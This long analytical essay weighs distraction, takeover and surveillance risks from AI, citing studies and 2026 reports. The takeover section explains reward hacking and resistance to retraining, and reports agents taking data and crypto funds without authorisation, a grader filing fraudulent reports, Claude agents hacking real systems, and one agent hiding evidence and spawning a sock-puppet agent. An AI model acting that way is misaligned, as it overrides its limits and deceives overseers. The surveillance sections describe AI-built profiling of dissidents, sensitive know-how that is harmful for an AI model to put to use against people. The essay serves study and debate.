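Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the diversion claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts, one group about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

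The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
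| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If existential stories crowded out immediate concerns, the figures in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it, though that study was not an exact repeat because it had no British participants. Its participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. So a few alarming headlines probably do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs.

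*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which goes too far. Participants could give every danger a high score, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes's own, more careful claim, published by the University of Zurich, was that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

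Testing the claim about money requires knowing what funders would otherwise have done. Suppose a foundation funds $10 million of studies on discrimination, then gives $5 million to research on misaligned AI. It has diverted money only if the $5 million came out of the budget for discrimination studies. Safety funding grows whether or not money is diverted, so growth alone doesn't show diversion. In law, evidence of diversion would be a bill on present harms that failed or was cut back because legislators had turned to extinction instead.

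The public does not seem easily distracted from present harms by talk of extinction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that chief executives issued new warnings in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But by that account, people were organising against present harms after years of talk about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, whereas concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, even campaigners who mainly fear extinction have a reason to talk about nearer harms.

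### Who gains from the talk

*Nature*'s editors suggest that a company can profit from warning that its product might kill everyone, because the image of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to have it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Gebru told Duran that the executives' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if someone else does. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Two days before the interview, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026).

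*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques the argument premise by premise. It suggests a simpler explanation for why fear and investment rose together, that ChatGPT increased both. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms. But it interprets OpenAI's agreements as an attempt to restrict discussion of all harms, which would be odd if the company were using one kind to hide another. Companies had ways to discourage criticism before extinction became a popular subject. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired Gebru in 2020 for writing a paper on the costs and biases of large language models.

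Share prices do not clearly support the theory either. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. The theory is also hard to test because it has been used to explain opposite outcomes. Gebru told Duran that companies had been amplifying the rhetoric ahead of selling shares to the public, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to sell them.

Some of the people warning about AI have little to gain from doing so. Futrelle, writing in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, wants aggressive regulation and cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, allow that the executives may be acting out of self-interest but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A self-interested warning can still be true, as when an arms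 manufacturer predicts a war. The critics have shown, more narrowly but still usefully, that legislators should distrust any safety measure that the companies can abandon when it becomes expensive.

### Old inequality by new means

Some critics do not accept that there are two separate sets of harms to rank. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues listed "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people" among the harms already under way. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, treats the power of the largest technology firms as the central problem, because nobody can hold the industry to account while those firms keep that power. Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the report, speaks of a "profound social and economic and political reshaping" in *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*.

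On this view, power can become entrenched without a coup. Language models learn from the internet, which Gebru describes as overwhelmingly Western and male. The models reproduce the views common there, and their output spreads through offices, schools and the web. The profits go to firms that were already rich, which can use the money to influence the rules. Each time this cycle repeats, the people at the bottom have fewer ways to object. This resembles the economic route to extreme power in the 80,000 Hours profile, except that it began years ago and first harms people who were already poor or excluded.

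*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds a misaligned superhuman system. It describes this work as a first step and calls for estimates of how likely each proposed connection is.

Such estimates are badly needed, because a small present harm does not show that a catastrophic one will follow. Someone the police arrest by mistake may be free the next day and may win compensation, whereas a permanent regime requires courts, voters and journalists all to keep failing. To show that such harms could lead to such a regime, the critics would have to show that they accumulate faster than people correct them. Their own reports are mixed on this. Duran introduced the interview with Gebru by announcing that in the November 2026 midterm elections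 American voters had just dealt "a crushing blow" to Silicon Valley's hopes of dominance. If so, at least one means of correction still works in the United States. None of this weakens the case for preventing wrongful arrests, which are harmful even if they lead to nothing worse.

The same objection applies to people who fear loss of control. Futrelle compares the 2026 hacking incidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can assume there are more. But more incidents of the same size would not amount to a takeover. Later systems would have to be more capable or harder to catch, and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks they could be.

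## The case that loss of control is the greater danger

People who consider loss of control the greater danger are worried about systems far more capable than the agents that hacked Hugging Face. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, described the outcome they fear in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In an AI takeover, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. If Donald Trump tried to stop them, he would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano worries that AI will leave presidents and executives as powerless as everyone else, whereas Amodei and Davidson and colleagues worry that it will make them too powerful.

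### From training to takeover

The argument begins with how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader may be a person or another program, but it can reward only what it can check. Suppose an agent that repairs faulty software earns a point whenever the program passes a set of tests. It can earn the point by fixing the fault or, if the grader doesn't look, by changing the tests so that anything passes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that a scoring program that misses the cheating "pays out anyway", and that such cheats then become more likely. Bengio thinks this may partly explain the Hugging Face attack.

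After enough rounds, the repair agent may have acquired the goal of passing tests instead of producing software that works. As long as engineers check its work closely, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so nobody notices the difference. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, as saying that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Some AI systems may have no goals in this sense, but *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) gives two reasons to expect that others will. Developers may design them that way because it is useful to be able to point a system at a goal, or goals may emerge from training without anyone designing them.

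Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, an idea that researchers call instrumental convergence. The repair agent would pass more tests if it had more computers, or the password to the grader's server. More computers would also help an agent trying to cure a disease. Neither agent needs to be hostile to anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this reasoning but adds that it does not lead every capable system to seek power, since much depends on the system and the limits it works under.

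Correction would usually interfere with the agent's goal. Suppose an engineer notices the altered tests and plans to retrain the repair agent. After retraining it would pass fewer tests, so an agent that could plan that far ahead would have a reason to hide what it had done or prevent the retraining. It would not need a survival instinct, because staying in operation would help it achieve its goal.

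Whether such a system could resist successfully depends on how capable it is and how much people have already entrusted to it. According to Bales, the usual grounds for concern are that AI systems may come to outnumber people, outperform them in many fields, and run much of the economy and the armed forces. Christiano (2026) expects this to happen fast. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, though he thinks it could take several years. He writes that the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Hinton compares the people left in charge to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

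Some of these steps are better supported than others. Graders sometimes reward cheating, and power is almost self-evidently useful. It is much less certain that training will produce goals so ambitious that a system would confront all of humanity to achieve them.

### Reasons for ranking it above oppression

One argument for putting loss of control first is that even a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys. Who should command AI matters only if somebody can, so on this view the technical problem of alignment has to come first. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment than they have now. He does not think a solution is close. According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI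 systems will find a solution themselves while rapidly becoming more capable.

Another reason is that people have outlived many tyrannies, whereas extinction would leave nobody to recover. Bales points out that an AI takeover would make extinction more likely even if the systems did not specifically aim to kill anyone, because many important decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity continues, and a takeover would remove that safeguard.

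But a takeover need not end in extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and says that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they did not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in scattered places and varied conditions, and some might adapt even to a global disaster. The point about recovery therefore distinguishes the deadliest takeovers from dictatorships that eventually fall, but does little to distinguish a takeover that people survive from a dictatorship that never ends. Bales notes that a takeover would exclude even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" from decisions about the future. Under a permanent dictatorship one person would still make those decisions, though whether that is better depends on the dictator.

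The last reason is that a would-be dictator who builds misaligned AI loses power too. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns of systems whose drives diverge from those of "any human overseer". Some people benefit from oppression and may fight to keep it, but nobody benefits from an AI takeover, so one might expect even ruthless leaders to be careful.

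Rulers share an interest in seeing alignment solved, but they may not wait for it before going ahead. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that developers press on even when they recognise problems, because they think someone else will if they don't. He considers it especially dangerous if the United States concludes that further development is unsafe only after the technology has reached an adversary. It must then either continue with something it believes to be dangerous or stop while its rival goes ahead. Fear of a rival's power could therefore lead a government to risk losing its own power to AI.

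Christiano also said that an AI system trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies or play people off against each other. If a government took drastic action to shut such a system down, ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the trouble or whether the government or technology companies were abusing AI. This links the two dangers in a less familiar way, because citizens who had already seen their government use AI against them would have good reason to disbelieve the government even when it was telling the truth.

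### What happened in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 incidents in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. Forlini describes several. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In the written reasoning that such systems produce as they work, it considered several times whether this was ethical before going ahead. Another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

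The hospital case fits the first step of the argument well. An automated grader assessed the agent's research but did not consistently flag the trespass, marking some of the answers correct and others incorrect. In the most recent incident, on 6 October, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

These cases show that agents can cross a limit after raising the question of permission themselves, but they do not show an agent gathering power for some distant purpose of its own. In the hospital and wallet cases, the agent was trying to finish its assigned task and had no further use for what it had taken once it finished. The count of 19 is also weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because it depends on how many runs OpenAI examined and how well it searched. The delays in detection are more troubling. OpenAI added four incidents in October, all from June,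 and had not known about three of them until August or September. An agent with more ambitious goals could have done a lot in that time. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other case as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but an earlier search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth case.

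Whether the four cases involved wrong goals is also debatable. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A system that breaks into a computer it believes is simulated may only be mistaken about the facts. Anthropic also seems to have found this hard to settle. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back.

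Christiano's own example comes closer to the last step, resistance to correction. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude agent published malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the person who maintained the software resisted, the agent hid evidence of what it had done. According to Field, it also created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. So a current system has deceived a person who could have stopped it. But it did so to complete a challenge that its testers had assigned, and a single software maintainer has far less power to stop an AI than a government does.

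Formal assessments of the newest models have been less alarming than the lectures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, but listed among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or might change suddenly as they grow. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the low rating as their best guess in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's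 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This is evidence against an imminent catastrophe from the models of July 2026, but not from later ones, because models that are safe only for lack of ability become less safe as their ability grows. The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their effort "relatively lightweight", and gave the company the right to veto publication, though they say it removed nothing. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic provided far more data. It again found the catastrophic risk low, but METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's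 early warning threshold for automating AI research. Christiano expects such automation to speed up everything else.

Christiano's warning of a "high risk" of takeover within three years deserves weight because he has thought about the subject for a long time and has changed his mind. He introduced his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) as "a little bit on the crazier end". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) calls him a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe. He now sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board and says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

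The case that loss of control is the greater danger still rests on judgement rather than measurement. Christiano says that his numerical estimates express subjective beliefs and do not come from a precise model. Better evidence may be hard to get, because Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to do well on such tests. Christiano adds that models can notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. These problems make good test results less reassuring without making them evidence of danger.

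### How much power a takeover would need

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, instead grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain great power and asks whether people would then lose theirs. He argues that they need not, and that treating power as a fixed quantity, which one side gains only when another loses it, confuses two meanings of the word. Power *over* people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power *to* do things is a wider ability to achieve one's aims, and it can grow for everyone at once. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more influential, and the patients can do more too. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power to do things. Concluding that humans would be disempowered requires further assumptions, which depend on what people stand to lose.

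| What could happen | What people would lose | What would make it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control by AI | AI systems can use human labour or have human interference to fear, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build good lives | AI systems take nearly all resources, or suppress even minor interference |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the course of civilisation | AI systems have goals that reach far into the future and need vast resources |

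Domination by AI requires a level of power within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. Systems that are too weak cannot control people, and systems strong enough to do so may have no reason to if they don't need human workers and human anger can't threaten them. Even systems within the zone might do better to trade with people than to use force. Countries often trade with their neighbours to get what they want because war harms even the winner, and people under attack could fight back with any AI they still controlled.

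The more extreme outcomes depend on how far a system's goals extend. Bales contrasts a trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, with one whose goal is to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The first could always use more resources, whereas the second has no reason to take over anything. If a system's demand for resources had no limit, it could ruin people without aiming to control them, by taking the land and energy they depend on, and this would not require a Goldilocks zone.

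Disenfranchisement could also be fairly comfortable. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would have no say in most of what happened, but they might live well, which few people under a dictatorship could expect.

Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether AI would disempower humanity. He thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if the strongest of these claims are true, even if some of the others are false. But he considers the existing arguments for the claims speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power without limit.

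Bales was writing in April 2024, and some of his ten claims look more secure now. Agents plainly pursue goals, AI outperforms people at more tasks, and companies have handed it more of their work. The claim about far-reaching goals has gained much less support, because the agents in the incidents that OpenAI and the UK institute reported were pursuing finite tasks. Bales also mentions that many systems with modest goals could together do what one insatiable system would, but he sets this possibility aside as too complex for his paper. It deserves a closer look now that about 1,200 agents have coordinated an attack on Hugging Face.

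### Repression with imperfect AI

Even if Christiano is right about the danger, that is not a reason to postpone dealing with oppression. Today's models already follow instructions well enough to draw up an interior ministry's list of likely protesters. METR's findings are not reassuring on this point, because a model that is too weak to escape from its developers may still be able to search a country's phone records.

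Nor does the ministry need perfect obedience. Suppose its system returns 10,000 names and gets 1,000 of them wrong because it took shortcuts that its graders never noticed. The ministry still has 9,000 of the people it wanted, and the mistakes may even be useful to it, since nobody can feel safe by staying out of politics. A plotter with a robot army is in a very different position. If a coup needs 50 units to hold their positions at the same time, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is

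0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. So the claim that nobody can rule with AI unless it obeys is persuasive about seizing power with machines. It is much less persuasive about watching and punishing people, where an unreliable system mostly harms those on the list.

Solving alignment would also leave open who gives the orders. Patel summarises the aim as a superintelligence that does "what we ask the way we mean it", but that "we" could be an electorate, a president or a company's board. If people put off the question until the technical work is done, whoever owns the system at the time will probably give the orders. On Christiano's own forecast, taking the two problems in turn would be risky, because AI research could go from full automation to superintelligence in six months. A legislature that waited for proof of alignment before deciding who should command such systems would then have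 very little time to pass a law.

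## What AI surveillance has done so far

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used the company's model, Claude, in place of a team of software engineers to build a surveillance platform named Lakana 360. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. The consultant probably worked with the state intelligence service.

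### From phone records to arrest

Surveillance of this kind has five steps, and Lakana 360 covers the first four:

1. Collection: the platform gathers call records, text messages and voice calls from the networks.
2. Identification: it recognises people by their voices, even if they change SIM cards.
3. Linking: it matches them against the national biometric registry and other state records.
4. Interpretation: it infers secret meetings, flags people who use encryption, and has a language model write a dossier on any phone number an officer enters.
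5. Action: officers decide whether to question someone, follow them, arrest them or do nothing.

AI has changed the steps of surveillance between collecting information and making an arrest, which used to need analysts. It matters least for collection and arrests, since governments tapped telephones long before they had AI, and a person still has to make the arrest.

Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. The platform's dossier component skips that check by default and keeps its data indefinitely. Anthropic does not report any arrest resulting from a dossier, but it cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. A dossier could therefore put its subject in danger.

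Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. Suppose a system identifies the right person 95 per cent of the time, links the right records 95 per cent of the time, and draws the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81 per cent of cases. Nearly one dossier in five would then contain an error, and the officer sees only a fluent summary.

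### The cost of reading everything

For years, intelligence agencies could collect far more than they could read. Ball (2026), who covered Edward Snowden's leak of US National Security Agency documents for the *Guardian*, describes this problem in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*. The agency's director wanted to "collect it all", but its analysts could not keep up. The agency spent billions of dollars, but when Congress asked for results, it could cite only one case, an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

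Some invented figures show the size of the problem. Suppose one million people each produce 10,000 words a day in messages and recorded speech, or ten billion words altogether. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading everything takes

10,000,000,000 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 83,000 people

That is close to the full-time staff of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, in 1989. At $50 a day each, the readers would cost about $4.2 million a day.

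Developers usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Ten billion words are therefore about 13 billion tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, a model could read them all for about $13,000 a day, or just over a cent per person watched. A model 25 times as expensive would still cost less than a tenth of the wages. Transcribing the speech would cost extra, but probably not enough to bring the total up to the wages.

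A model that reads everything can still flag many of the wrong people. If 100 of the million are organising a protest and the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it returns about 10,000 innocent people along with the organisers. A police force that wants only the organisers must then investigate all of them, so it is again limited by how many staff it has. A government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people can skip the investigation.

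The amount of labour AI saves varies from case to case. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office where an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. If each tweet had 20 words, one person could have read them all in about five working weeks, so AI saved time on a job that was already feasible.

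In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. None of the surveillance operations Anthropic found used its most powerful models.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

The best-documented system of mass surveillance, in Xinjiang in western China, is older than today's language models. Police and other officials there use a phone app connected to a database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information about residents and flags some of them as potentially threatening.

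Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained a copy of the app, which was publicly available online, and spent a year working out from its code what it does. The Berlin security firm Cure53 did a technical assessment. Their work exposed the interpretation step, which governments normally keep secret. According to the South China Morning Post, the system singled out 36 types of person for attention. Ordinary behaviour, such as avoiding the front door or not socialising with neighbours, could count as suspicious.

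Human Rights Watch found that the authorities detained some of the people the platform flagged and sent them to political education camps. The wider crackdown affected 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people. That figure covers everyone in the camps, whether or not the platform flagged them. The app's code shows what officials looked for, but not how many detainees the platform had selected.

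The platform restricted the movement of people outside the camps. In the Taipei Times (2019), Wang, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch, described "a series of bigger pens that are like virtual fences". The Chinese government says the measures are necessary to prevent terrorism and develop the region's economy. Human Rights Watch considers the surveillance illegal and the detentions arbitrary.

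At least in 2019, AI surveillance in Xinjiang still depended on a large security force, which also qualifies the argument that AI lets rulers do without people. The platform flagged people for officials to investigate, but officials still had to enter data, question residents and guard the camps.

### Facial recognition at protests

In June 2026, students in New Delhi began protesting over alleged leaks and irregular grading of India's medical entrance exam. According to BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* (2026), the protest grew into a 36-day sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a designated protest site. Rahim (2026), a member of the upper house of parliament, petitioned the Supreme Court against the police's use of facial recognition there, and said the organisers had permission to protest.

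The police brought photographers, smart glasses, AI-equipped cameras and at least one van with live facial recognition. This software turns each passer-by's face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from stored photographs. *The Surveillance State Comes to India's Gen Z Protests* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes a journalist's video of the van's screen, which appears to show protesters' names, their matched photographs and the probability of each match. Students told BOOM that officers had fingerprinted them without arresting them. Some said the police had threatened to send their pictures to their parents, universities and future employers.

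The Supreme Court heard that Delhi police used facial recognition to identify 2,873 people at a CJP protest, according to Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest*. In an affidavit described in Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* (2026), the police deny mass surveillance and say they did not profile everyone at the protest. This assurance is narrower than it sounds, because the software has to scan every face in view to find the ones on its list.

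The News Minute's *Explained* cites a 2019 *Indian Express* investigation, which found that one of the force's three face databases contained "rabble-rousers and miscreants" whose pictures came from protest footage. Such a database can make someone a target at a demonstration just because they attended an earlier one.

Some of the matches were wrong. OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the system placed at least 25 people at the protest while they were in jail. If all 25 were among the 2,873, they make up just under 1 per cent. But the true error rate could be much higher, because few wrongly matched people have prison records to prove they were elsewhere.

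India has no law on police use of facial recognition, according to Dawn's *Modi faces challenge from activists over surveillance at India youth protest*. The government's lawyer called the checks "absolutely necessary" and said it was "ironical" to claim privacy at a public gathering. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) traced the Delhi system to a January 2018 court order for police to use facial recognition to find missing children. Within two years, police were also using it to monitor peaceful protests. The Supreme Court agreed in August 2026 to hear Rahim's challenge, but the court has not ruled the practice illegal, according to Brut.

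The danger a protester faces from being recognised depends on what other powers the police have. According to Amnesty International, during the protests the authorities invoked a law that lets the police detain people for up to 12 months without access to a lawyer. The police called this a routine administrative measure.

Even so, the students kept protesting until the education minister resigned, and the government promised a panel to overhaul the exam system. One protest is not enough to show whether facial recognition usually deters people.

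Police can also use facial recognition before a protest starts. In Russia, according to CIVICUS, the authorities use it to stop people who joined earlier protests from joining new ones. This is probably more effective than identifying a crowd afterwards, because people who never arrive cannot encourage others by being there. Hungarian law has given the authorities power to identify anyone at a Pride event, and CIVICUS says participants risk fines and organisers up to a year in prison. Such a power may frighten people even if the police never use it.

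In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, in a case brought by Cardiff resident Ed Bridges. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The judges did not ban the technology, and British police still use it, including at protests, according to CIVICUS. Its use is usually justified as a way to find wanted criminals and prevent terrorism.

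A watchlist of people wanted for violent crimes is much easier to justify than one of people who have attended demonstrations. The cameras work the same way with either list, so protection has to come from rules about the list and from someone outside the police who can enforce them.

### Immigration checks in the United States

Accounts of AI in US immigration enforcement often mix what agencies do with what they could do. Ball's article opens with an explicitly hypothetical scene in which immigration agents arrive in a city whose residents are organising against them. Hundreds of AI-run accounts have already infiltrated the residents' chat groups, and facial recognition is ready to identify individuals who cross a police line. Ball argues that all the necessary technology exists and is widely used.

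The scenario relies partly on bulk datasets that federal agencies can buy legally. If someone once used an anonymous social media account to log in to a delivery service, a record may link that account to their name and home address. An agency's purchase of such data shows that it has the means to identify someone, but not whom it has looked up or what happened to them.

The US State Department checks student visa applicants' social media, as EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe* (2026) notes, and justifies the checks on grounds of national security. Foreigners who want to study in the United States therefore have a reason to hesitate to criticise its government, even while they are still at home. But officers can review profiles themselves, so the policy alone does not show how much of the checking AI does.

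Amnesty International (2026) warns that tools made by the technology companies Palantir and Babel Street threaten migrants and pro-Palestinian student protesters. The concern about what these tools make possible is reasonable, but a record of people whom the authorities used them to find and deport would be stronger evidence.

Migrants are easy to watch because they have to deal with officials and can seldom refuse their requests. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) describes immigration authorities around the world using GPS tags, phone searches, language recognition, and bone and dental scans. Some of the information may be inaccurate, but it can still influence life-changing decisions.

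### Five technologies in Privacy International's report

Privacy International's global report of October 2026 covers facial recognition, social media monitoring, spyware, mass interception of communications, and extraction of data from mobile phones. The group finds that both democracies and autocracies use these technologies to control people, often without a clear legal basis, independent oversight or redress for those affected. Some governments have banned face coverings at protests so that facial recognition can work. Privacy International concludes that some of the technologies are so intrusive by design that no one should use them.

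The report is a collection of examples, so it is good evidence that abuses occur in many countries but poor evidence of how common they are in any of them. Much of what it describes does not depend on AI. Spyware copies messages from a phone without the owner's knowledge, and phone extraction tools copy them once officials have the device. Both were in use before language models could analyze the messages.

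AI makes those older tools more useful. If a seized phone holds a million words of messages, an officer reading at the speed assumed above needs more than eight working days to read them. A force that seizes 1,000 phones would probably only search most of them for a few keywords. With a language model, it could ask the same detailed questions about every phone.

### Repression across borders

Distance used to give exiles some protection. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025) reports that 48 governments used direct, physical repression against people in 103 other countries between 2014 and 2024. ECNL (2026) defines digital transnational repression as states or their proxies using digital technology to monitor, intimidate or silence people across borders.

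Until recently, most warnings about AI in this field were based on what the technology could do. Anthropic's September report described actual cases. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), published on the website Just Security, examines them. All three are researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital threats to civil society. The cases had reached very different stages when Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

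| Operator | What the operator used Claude for | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Probable contractor for Chinese state security | Profiling and recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria | In use: the operator was exchanging messages with targets |
| The same operator | Mass complaints and bot attacks against exiled Uyghur journalists | Planned |
| Chinese local security bureau | Daily briefings on dissidents abroad, with the route of a march in Vancouver | In routine use |
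| Iranian security unit | A browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested social media identities | In use |
| Commercial surveillance vendor | Sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by politics and location, and preparing more than 255 fake accounts | Pilot |

The Syrian case is the most disturbing. The operator, who spoke no Arabic, gave Claude conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and had it look for people who were under financial stress or separated from their families. Claude then drafted messages to them in Syrian dialect and translated their replies as they came in. The operator took particular note of which targets still had relatives in Xinjiang. That information is most useful to someone who can threaten those relatives, which would require help from the security services inside China. Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator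 was a contractor rather than a state agency.

*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (Pundyk et al., 2026) summarises these cases and describes four changes in them. AI reduces the need for linguists, analysts and engineers. It can assemble scattered public information into a profile of someone's contacts, politics and whereabouts. It lets a few staff carry out routine daily surveillance, as in one Chinese operation that processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Its output can also support coercion or physical surveillance.

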